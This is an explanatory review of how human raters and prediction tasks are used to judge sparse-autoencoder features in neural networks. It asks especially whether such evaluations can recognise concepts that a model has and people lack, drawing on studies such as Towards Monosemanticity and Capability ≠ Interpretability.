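# Human evaluation of interpretability features when a model's concepts exceed human ones

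## What a learned feature is and what a rater sees

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work consists of breaking the network's internal activity into parts, called features, and working out what each feature responds to. To check how well this has worked, researchers often show a feature to a person, the rater, who judges whether it makes sense. The result is an interpretability score. This practice more or less assumes that a good feature is one a person can recognise, an assumption that becomes less reliable when the network is better than people at the task.

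Suppose a feature inside a strong chess program becomes active on twenty positions out of many thousands. A strong human player studies the twenty and finds nothing they have in common. The feature may be a meaningless by-product of the method that extracted it, or the positions may share something that the program relies on and the player has no concept for. The player would give the feature the same low rating in both cases.

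A missing concept is a plausible explanation in chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for concepts that the program AlphaZero has and people lack. Four grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrate those concepts. An engine is a program that analyses positions and chooses moves, and the best engines have long been stronger than any human. Players and engines can both have an Elo rating, which is calculated from results against rated opponents; a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76 percent. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, contains a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at what is worth playing. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero combines this network with a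 tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies, using the policy to choose which lines to follow and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search can therefore influence a move as much as the network does, whereas a feature is part of the network alone.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers of units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces a number, its activation, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token produces a new vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small language model with one such layer of 512 neurons, so there are 512 numbers to explain per token.

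Single neurons are often a poor choice to show a rater, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in Bricken and colleagues' model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for why a network would end up like this. The layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature can be any direction in that space, not just one along an axis. A space with *n* axes has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons,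 which is called superposition. The drawback is that features interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. In one of the paper's toy networks, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

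That demonstration used very small networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it comes on in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions even though there is no superposition.

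Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among them, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In the methods that raters mostly deal with, a feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit that detects one.

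### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation vector

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a few features at a time. Write **x** for the activation vector, **f** for the list of feature activations and **x̂** for the rebuilt vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, there are two steps and a loss:

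Encoder: **f** = ReLU(E(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Decoder: **x̂** = D**f** + **b**

Loss: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁, averaged over the training data

E and D are tables of learned weights, **b** and **c** are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ. Penalizing this sum makes the autoencoder sparse.

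Suppose a layer has two neurons and an autoencoder has three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with all constants set to zero. The activation vector is (3, 4), and the encoder's weights for the three features are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activations by these weights and adds the results, giving 3 − 4 = −1 for feature one, −6 + 4 = −2 for feature two, and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for feature three. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which leaves **f** = (0, 0, 5). The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals the original activation vector.

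But 3 units of feature one plus 4 units of feature two would also give (3, 4). Both options rebuild the vector with zero error, so the vector alone doesn't determine which to use. Training pushes towards the single feature because its penalty is 5λ, compared with 7λ for the pair.

The penalty has side effects. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) could grow to (6, 8), an activation of 0.5 would give the same output as 5 does now, and the penalty would fall tenfold without anything becoming sparser. Designers therefore fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes activations slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the exact copy has a total loss of 1.00, while an activation of 4.9 has a total loss of 0.99 (0.01 in error and 0.98 in penalty). Several newer designs avoid this, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations, as Barez and colleagues describe.

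Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096 features.

### The rater's display

A direction is a list of 512 numbers. No one can judge it by reading the numbers, so raters judge it from a display of evidence, and what they can conclude depends a good deal on what the display contains.

A rater mainly sees text snippets in which the feature is active, with the relevant token highlighted. Showing only the snippets with the highest activation can mislead, because Bricken and colleagues found that many polysemantic neurons then appear to respond to one thing. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but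 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 98 percent of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25 percent of those on which the feature is barely active. A rater who saw only the weakest activations would find it much harder to tell what the feature responds to.

The display also lists the tokens that become more likely to come next when the feature is active. For the Arabic feature, these are mostly pieces of Arabic characters. The list is nearly exact in a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the output is nearly linear, but it is a rougher guide in deeper networks. Finally, the display shows the effects of ablation. The researchers subtract the feature's contribution from the activation vector, run the rest of the network, and underline the tokens whose predictions get better or worse. For a chess network, an equivalent display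 would show positions from across the activation range and the moves that the feature makes more likely.

A rater can have all this and still not be able to tell what a feature represents. Bricken and colleagues had three features that respond to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third, number 1544, followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it responded especially strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When the researchers decoded the top examples for each feature, they found stretches of readable text only in those for number 1544. That feature responds to base64 strings that encode text.

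So a feature that looks like noise to a competent person may still follow a definite rule. This case is easier than the chess one. The researchers already had the concept of encoded text and could confirm their guess with a standard decoding tool, while the chess player may have neither the concept nor a tool to check it.

### Four things that "a good feature" can mean

Calling a feature good can mean that people can understand it, that it responds to one consistent property, that the network uses it, or that it matches how the network divides up the problem. These claims are usually made together, but it helps to separate them because a feature can meet one criterion and fail another.

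A rater reports directly on whether they understand a feature. Bricken and colleagues had no metric that they trusted more than human judgment when they wrote, and one of them scored features by hand against a rubric. Yet Elhage and colleagues had already chosen not to make human understanding part of the definition of a feature. They argued that if AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, found some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to say that the program had no such feature. This separation is hard to maintain. For example, Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, but a page later they use "feature" for any representation of a *human-interpretable* concept. This leaves no name for a feature that represents a concept no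 person has.

A feature's consistency depends on what it responds to, whether or not anyone can say what that is. Feature 1544 was just as consistent before the researchers worked out what it responded to as it was afterward. When a property is easy to compute, a program can measure consistency without a rater. Bricken and colleagues wrote a simple test for Arabic script and found a correlation of 0.74 between the test and the feature. The correlation is below 1 partly because the feature doesn't respond to the Arabic prefix "al-", which a different feature covers. No one can write such a test for an unidentified property, which is the difficulty with the twenty chess positions.

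The network may not use every feature an autoencoder finds, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations and could pick up patterns in the data that play no part in the network's output. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features it found respond to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". A rater could easily interpret these features, and they are very consistent, but they belong to a network that does nothing useful. In the trained model, however, removing the Arabic feature made Arabic text harder to predict, and forcing features to high values changed the generated text in the way their interpretations suggested.

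Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied a related gap on a larger scale. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering, meaning how well amplifying their features changes the model's output in the intended direction. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only the features with the strongest effect on the model's predictions, the association disappeared. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study compared whole autoencoders, language models judged both interpretability and steering, and steering a network with a feature doesn't quite show that the network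 relies on that feature when no one amplifies it.

The remaining claim, that a feature matches the network's own way of dividing up the problem, is the most ambitious and the least secure. The vector (3, 4) had two exact descriptions, and the penalty chose between them. Real activations leave the same kind of freedom, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls such features underdetermined as mechanisms. The features found also depend on how many the autoencoder has. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, with 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Chance also affects the result. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often have fewer than half their features in common. However, when Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different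 starting point, the typical feature had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. Something real seems to recur, though perhaps not at the level of the individual feature. Bricken and colleagues remain agnostic on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features.

For the chess player's problem, it is useful to call a feature good if it captures something the network reliably represents and acts on, whether or not people can name it. A low score from a rater is still some evidence against a feature's quality in this sense, because junk features exist and raters can't make sense of them. Bricken and colleagues set aside 292 of their 4,096 features that were active on fewer than one token in a million. Almost no features of that kind made sense to them, and they attributed the whole group to the autoencoder's training. But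 Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, found a similar group in another model, and nearly all its members detected the same direction. The direction turned up again from different random starting points, which Nanda took as a sign that it belonged to the model and was not an artefact. However, when Nanda trained an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a similar group formed around a new one, which is evidence for an artefact. Nanda could not work out what the original direction stood for.

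## Ratings: asking people whether a feature makes sense

The most direct way to get an interpretability score is to show someone the display for a feature and ask whether the feature makes sense to them. Bricken and colleagues turned that question into a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. It has six steps:

1. Form an interpretation of the feature, using the snippets from the whole activation range and the tokens that the feature makes more likely.
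2. Rate your confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how well the highlighted tokens in the snippets fit it, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how well the tokens that the feature makes more likely fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some of the tokens in step 4 don't fit, check whether the feature has a clearly larger effect on the ones that do. Score 1 if so, and 0 if not or if the step doesn't apply.
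6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The maximum total score is 14, although the maximum scores for the individual steps add up to 15. A rater who gives full marks at step 4 has found no stray tokens, so step 5 doesn't apply.

### A clear feature and an unreadable one

The Arabic script feature would score very well. A rater would confidently write "text in Arabic script" at step 1 (3 points). Nearly every token among the strong activations fits this interpretation (5). Most of the tokens that the feature makes more likely also fit, and they form a separate cluster far to the right on a graph of effect sizes. The rater could give 3 points for this at step 4, or 2 at step 4 and 1 for the separation at step 5. The interpretation is narrow (3), so the total is 14.

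The rater scores one activation interval at a time, using the interpretation of the whole feature. Where the Arabic feature is barely active, most tokens don't fit the interpretation, so step 3 might score only one point. If the other scores carry over, the total is still 10. Even a zero at step 3 would leave 9, and the researchers counted anything above 8 as "quite interpretable", a threshold they call very subjective.

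The polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, Korean text and more gets a total score of 0. A rater looking for a single description finds none, so confidence is 0. In steps 3 and 4, the rater scores how well the evidence fits an interpretation, and here there isn't one. Step 5 doesn't apply, and there is no interpretation to rate for specificity.

Every step after the first refers back to the interpretation, so the rubric scores a feature paired with one rater's hypothesis about it. A rater with no hypothesis, such as the chess player with the twenty positions, will give a score of about zero whatever the feature is. The rubric has no step where a rater can record that the examples seem to belong together for a reason they can't state.

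A hypothesis that is only roughly right causes the opposite problem. A rater who never decoded the strings that activate feature 1544 would probably interpret it as "base64". All the strong examples would fit that interpretation, and the rater might deduct only a point or two for specificity. The feature could score 12 without anyone noticing that the strings encode text.

### One rater, 412 intervals

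Adam Jermyn, who had designed the rubric with a co-author, did the blinded scoring for Bricken and colleagues, covering 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which the researchers take to mean that the annotator "could not even form a hypothesis" about it. Intervals with higher activations fitted the interpretations better. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that each feature was at a small angle to the direction they would ideally have found.

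A lenient rater is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, so the comparison between features and neurons looks reliable. The score of zero for neurons means that this rater, using this display, found no single description for a neuron. It doesn't mean that the network doesn't use them, since neurons are the units it computes with.

The study had only one rater, so it could not measure agreement between raters. The score also depends on how long the rater keeps trying. The researchers mention features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after a closer look, so a score of zero may not be final.

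### More raters and simpler questions

The studies that followed used more people and gave up the rubric. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that decides which features are active separately from how strongly, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first decision, so the penalty no longer makes activations too low. To find out whether the new features were as understandable as the old ones, the researchers asked raters to decide whether there was an explanation for each feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". Raters wrote the explanation down if they had one and chose Yes, Maybe or No.

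Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came in random order, with no indication of which autoencoder, layer or part of the network they belonged to. The exception was one group of Gemma features, which raters scored separately because of a debugging problem, knowing which part of the network they came from. With No counted as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that the gated features were at least comparable.

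In the first model, each of the five raters judged one gated and one ordinary feature at each of fifteen places in the network. That makes 150 ratings for 150 features, so no feature had a second rater. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared each rater's verdicts on gated features with the same rater's verdicts on ordinary ones, which prevents a strict or generous rater from distorting the result. This is a sensible way to compare two kinds of autoencoder, but it can't show whether a second person would have understood a feature that the first one rejected.

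Much the same team later compared the gated design with the one that keeps only the *k* largest activations and with a new one, JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold below which it counts as inactive. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, 405 ratings in all, and rated the three designs about equally. The answers were again Yes, Maybe and No, but the question was now whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, that is, whether it responded mostly to one thing. A rater could in principle answer Yes without being able to name that thing, but it is hard to see what in a set of text snippets would persuade them if they couldn't name it.

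### Features that the network uses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked for a rating from 0 to 100, and they also knew something about what each feature does. They had searched a small language model for circuits, meaning the sets of features with the largest causal effect on a particular behaviour. One behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject across a clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like *does*". The other was a classifier's ability to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Raters saw the tokens that activated a feature most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and a series of examples. The mean ratings were:

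| | Chosen at random | Largest effect on verb agreement | Largest effect on the professions task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Among autoencoder features, those that matter to the behaviour are easier to understand than those picked at random. This gives some support to the hope that features people can understand are also features the network uses. Among neurons, importance makes almost no difference, so being useful to the network isn't enough to make something understandable. The tasks also make the features easier to rate, because they involve concepts people already have. Many features in the professions circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, and others detect words about nursing or academia. High ratings for these features are little evidence of whether people could understand the features behind a chess move that no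 one can explain.

When the concepts are familiar, though, people can correctly identify what the network uses. The professions classifier had learned from biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person went through its features and marked those that seemed irrelevant to profession, and Marks and colleagues removed them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while its accuracy as a predictor of gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. They could not do the same with neurons, because they could not interpret the neurons' activation patterns.

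The paper calls its raters crowdworkers, but they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to vary more. Even these raters tended to describe a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, though they all know what a plural noun is. If raters miss a concept they have because they are looking for another kind, they are unlikely to do better with a concept they don't have. Marks and colleagues treat the problem as a flaw in the instructions that different wording might fix, which seems plausible for plural nouns.

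### A high bar, and what it may exclude

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) uses the strictest definition of an interpretable feature. Attention layers are the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. Two of the authors together inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder. For each feature, they saw the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, random examples that activated it less strongly, and its approximate effects on the model's output. Unlike raters in the other studies, they also saw which earlier tokens the feature drew its information from and which parts of the attention layer produced it. To count as interpretable, a feature needed a clear pattern, typically one that held in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. Across the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an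 early language model from OpenAI, 80 percent of the features passed.

Kissane and colleagues expected errors in both directions. Raters might be too confident about a feature that responds to several things, or they might "miss more abstract features that are hard to spot" with the display. The results give some reason to take the second worry seriously. The researchers describe features in the middle layers (4 to 9) as increasingly abstract, and the share of interpretable features falls from 97 percent in layer 4 to 60 percent in layer 8. But the autoencoders for those layers may have been worse. The share was also low in layer 11, at 63 percent, although features there should be less abstract again. With 30 features per layer, the estimates are also very uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for layer 8 runs from about 41 to 77 percent.

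The two raters also skipped features that did not activate even once in 100,000 inputs, just as Bricken and colleagues had set aside their rarest group. Leaving out such features is reasonable if they are junk, but since nobody rated them, the percentages can't show whether a few of them stand for something rare and unfamiliar.

These studies are hard to compare because they define "interpretable" differently. It can mean that a rater has an explanation for the strongest examples, that the feature mostly responds to one thing, that it deserves a high number out of 100, or that a pattern holds in every top example. The 80 percent reported by Kissane and colleagues and the mean of 52.8 reported by Marks and colleagues are therefore not on the same scale. Nearly all the raters were researchers in machine learning or interpretability, which suits a language model trained on ordinary text. For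 a network that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins, they would lack many concepts that experts in those fields have, so a low score would be even weaker evidence.

### The same feature on a different display

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far a feature's score depends on how the feature is displayed. They used 100 random features from DINOv3, a network that processes images. For each feature, they made three sets of four pictures, using a different method for each set, and tuned the methods so that the pictures activated the feature to a similar degree. Four people and two language models described what the pictures in each set had in common and gave a score from 1 to 4, without being told which method had produced the set.

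The average human rating was 1.92 for a method that adjusts an image directly until the feature responds, and 1.95 for one that searches for a text prompt whose pictures activate the feature. It was 2.92 for a third method, which uses the feature's activation to steer an image generator and keeps the results close to natural pictures. The same people rated the same features each time, so changing the display raised the average by about one point on a scale that spans only three.

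Part of that gain may come from picture quality, because the instructions gave credit for informative images as well as for a clear shared concept. Even so, 1.92 is not a fact about the features. Making the display easier to read also has a drawback. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural-looking pictures may leave out evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural to people. The missing evidence could well include anything the network relies on that no person has a concept for.

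### People as a check on automated raters

Human rating is slow, so by 2025 and 2026 language models often did the scoring, as in the ranking of 90 autoencoders by Wang and colleagues, and people checked the scores. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 100 features from each kind of autoencoder from 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions) to 1 (no discernible pattern). Human annotators then scored 100 features using the same instructions. They matched GPT-4o's score on 91 features and never differed from it by more than two points.

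The paper concludes that its scores "reflect feature quality rather than artifacts of automated scoring". The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for the annotators on features like these. It doesn't show that the annotators' scores reflect feature quality, because a person and a language model who both find no pattern will agree on a score of 1. The instructions also ask for the type of each feature, and one category covers punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments and noise, so a feature that follows a grammatical rule could get the same label as one that follows no rule.

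Other checks are smaller. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of automated interpretations for 40 features on a five-point scale, without seeing the system's scores or each other's. With 4 as the pass mark, one researcher matched the system on 38 features and the other on 37. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two language models instead of people as blinded raters. The models scored each display for coherence from 1 to 5 and gave either a short label or the verdict "no clear concept". They found a label for 84 percent of the features from the most compressed autoencoder in the comparison and 100 percent of those from the standard one. The ratings don't show whether the remaining 16 percent are meaningless or represent something that neither model could name.

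Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use another method that doesn't need raters. They compare the features of image models with concepts that people have already labelled in the data, then alter those attributes in the images to see whether the matched features respond as expected. This is cheaper and more repeatable than asking for opinions, and the alterations test more than a correlation. But a feature can only match a label that somebody has thought of, so the list of labels limits the score, instead of a rater's knowledge.

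Experts still do the work that needs judgment. For *DECODE* (2026), three interpretability researchers with one to three years' experience diagnosed what goes wrong when a language model describes features and sorted the problems into five categories. The study used in-depth sessions instead of a controlled experiment because the task requires so much background knowledge. Elsewhere, researchers increasingly ask participants to do something with a description instead of giving an opinion of it. Annotators in *SAEExplainer* (2026) picked which of two texts would activate a feature, and those in *C2R* (2026) predicted activations, so their answers could be right or wrong.

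## Prediction tasks: testing whether people understand a feature

A rater who feels sure they understand a feature may be wrong, and their opinion alone can't reveal the mistake. If the rater predicts which new inputs will activate the feature, anyone can run the network and check. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called for firmer evidence of this sort. They thought evaluations of interpretability largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They considered such judgments a reasonable first check, since people are the right ones to ask whether something is understandable. But the judgments can't show whether one method is more interpretable than another, or whether a result would carry over to a new use.

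Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluations, the most demanding kind, experts do their actual work, such as diagnosing patients, with the explanation to help them. Human-grounded evaluations simplify the task so that lay participants can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluations replace people with a formal measure such as sparsity, which makes most sense once human experiments have validated the measure. For human-grounded evaluation, they suggest tasks such as forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will do. For a feature, the display is the explanation, and the person predicts whether a new input will activate the feature.

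The chess player from earlier would study the twenty positions and then pick which of two new ones activates the feature. A player who has a feel for the pattern but can't describe it could do well here, but would score about zero on the rubric that Bricken and colleagues used. Prediction tasks are therefore fairer to concepts that people half understand, though a player who notices nothing will still perform at chance.

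### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind inside an image classifier. They studied channels, each of which is one detector applied at every position in the image. Participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. Someone guessing in this design, called two-alternative forced choice, would be right 50 percent of the time.

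Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 percent when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the channel. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Ten people took part in this experiment. In a second experiment, with 23 people, those familiar with such networks did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues had not expected that, but the photographs show everyday things, so knowing about networks may not help much.

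The results also differed from people's opinions. Participants varied greatly in how understandable they found the synthetic images, although the images clearly helped them. Channels that other researchers had singled out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine image models. They thought larger models might be easier to understand, partly because a model with more units has less need for superposition. They picked 84 units at random from each model, had 30 people judge each unit, and kept about 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 percent on every model. None of the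 newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine, which Borowski and colleagues had used.

People could score 80 percent without learning much about how a unit behaves in general, because the two photographs came from the extremes of its activations, where the choice is easiest. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs. The strongly activating one now came from the 99th percentile, still above nearly all other images, and the weakly activating one was correspondingly milder. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one.

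Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, but nobody saw the same unit twice, so the feedback could not help them learn an unfamiliar one. The test measures what a person can recognise from a single display, so a chess player who needed fifty positions to grasp a new idea would fail it.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more basic flaw. Participants can choose correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to. If several of the weakly activating examples show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, they can pick the other photograph.

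To measure how often this happens, they kept the weakly activating examples and replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacement images carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who rely on understanding should score 50 percent. On ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6 percent (51.3 to 55.9).

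Subtracting each model's baseline from its score reverses the ranking of the two models. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

Instead of subtracting the baseline, we can estimate how often people understand the unit. Suppose they understand it in a share *u* of trials and always answer those correctly, and in the remaining trials they do as well as the control group, whose accuracy is *b*. Their overall accuracy is then *a* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, which gives *u* = (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). For ResNet-50, this is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5 percent. For ViT-B/32, it is 0.264/0.464, or 56.9 percent. By this measure, the two models are nearly equal, which fits the original study, where most differences between models were not statistically significant. The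 control experiment is convincing evidence that raw scores from different models aren't comparable, but much weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a different task for features of a language model. It derives from an older test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong among words from one topic. The steps are:

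1. Choose one tenth of the feature's activation range at random, for example its weakest or strongest activations.
2. Draw four text snippets from that tenth, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
3. Add an intruder, a snippet that activates other features but not this one, and highlight some of its tokens at random.
4. Ask the participant which of the five is the intruder.

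On 56 features from the small language model SmolLM2, people averaged 65 percent correct, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Their average was 78 percent when the snippets came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, so the 65 percent reflects the performance of two specialists at most, and the study doesn't show how anyone else would do. The scores for single features are also rough, because each feature got only about 10 to 20 trials. Someone who guesses on ten trials will get four or more right about 12 percent of the time, so a score of 40 percent on one feature is weak evidence that anyone understood it. The average over 56 features is much more reliable.

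The highlighting may also reveal the intruder. Many features are active on several tokens in a row, whereas the intruder's highlights are scattered at random, and a participant might notice this without understanding the feature. An experiment like the one by Colin and colleagues could measure how much this cue helps participants.

Paulo and Belrose designed the task partly to avoid written explanations. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell activating examples from others, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase. This makes the test closer to how a chess master recognizes that a position "feels" like a certain type. A feature still counts as uninterpretable when people have no such intuition.

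In a variation, all five snippets activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd one 51 percent of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, it succeeded about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. If each feature were an on-off detector for one thing, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would score about 20 percent in both cases. A test that uses only strong activations can therefore miss part of what a feature does.

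### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced forced choice with two tasks that offer no wrong option to eliminate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models and chose the features that mattered most to a classifier's decisions about a fixed set of images. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others wrote a short description of the feature. Colin and colleagues call the first localizability and the second semanticity.

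A heatmap also determines the score for a click. Let *p* be the share of the new photograph's pixels that are no hotter than the one the participant clicked, and let *m* be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score *s* is:

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active on a dog's ear and almost nowhere else, so that 80 percent of the pixels are cooler than average and *m* = 0.8. A click near the ear lands on a pixel hotter than 95 percent of the others and scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or 0.875. A click on the dog's back lands on a pixel hotter than 60 percent of the others and scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8, or 0.375. A click on a pixel of exactly average heat scores 0.5 for any feature, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

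However, a person who clicks at random has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5*m*, not 0.5, because a random click is equally likely to have any value of *p*. The expected score is 0.35 for the dog's ear and reaches 0.5 only when *m* is 0.5, as it might be for a feature that is active over much of the image. So the formula penalizes models whose features are active in small areas. In practice, people who don't understand a feature probably click on the most prominent object instead of at random, and another control experiment would be needed to measure how they score.

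Colin and colleagues scored each description using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The score is the similarity between the participant's words and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score about 0.19. They also recorded how closely participants' descriptions agreed and how confident participants felt.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Two of the six models are supervised, meaning that they learned from labelled photographs to name what is in them. The other four are foundation models, trained on much larger collections for general use. The median scores were:

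| Model | Type | Clicks | Clicks, second heatmap method | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 |

Every foundation model scores below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, in all three columns. Unstable features don't explain the gap. When Colin and colleagues kept only features that also appeared in a second autoencoder with a different random start, no model's click score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on how the heatmaps are made. With the same clicks, ViT-B led DINOv3 by 6.4 points under the first heatmap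 method but by only 1.4 under the second.

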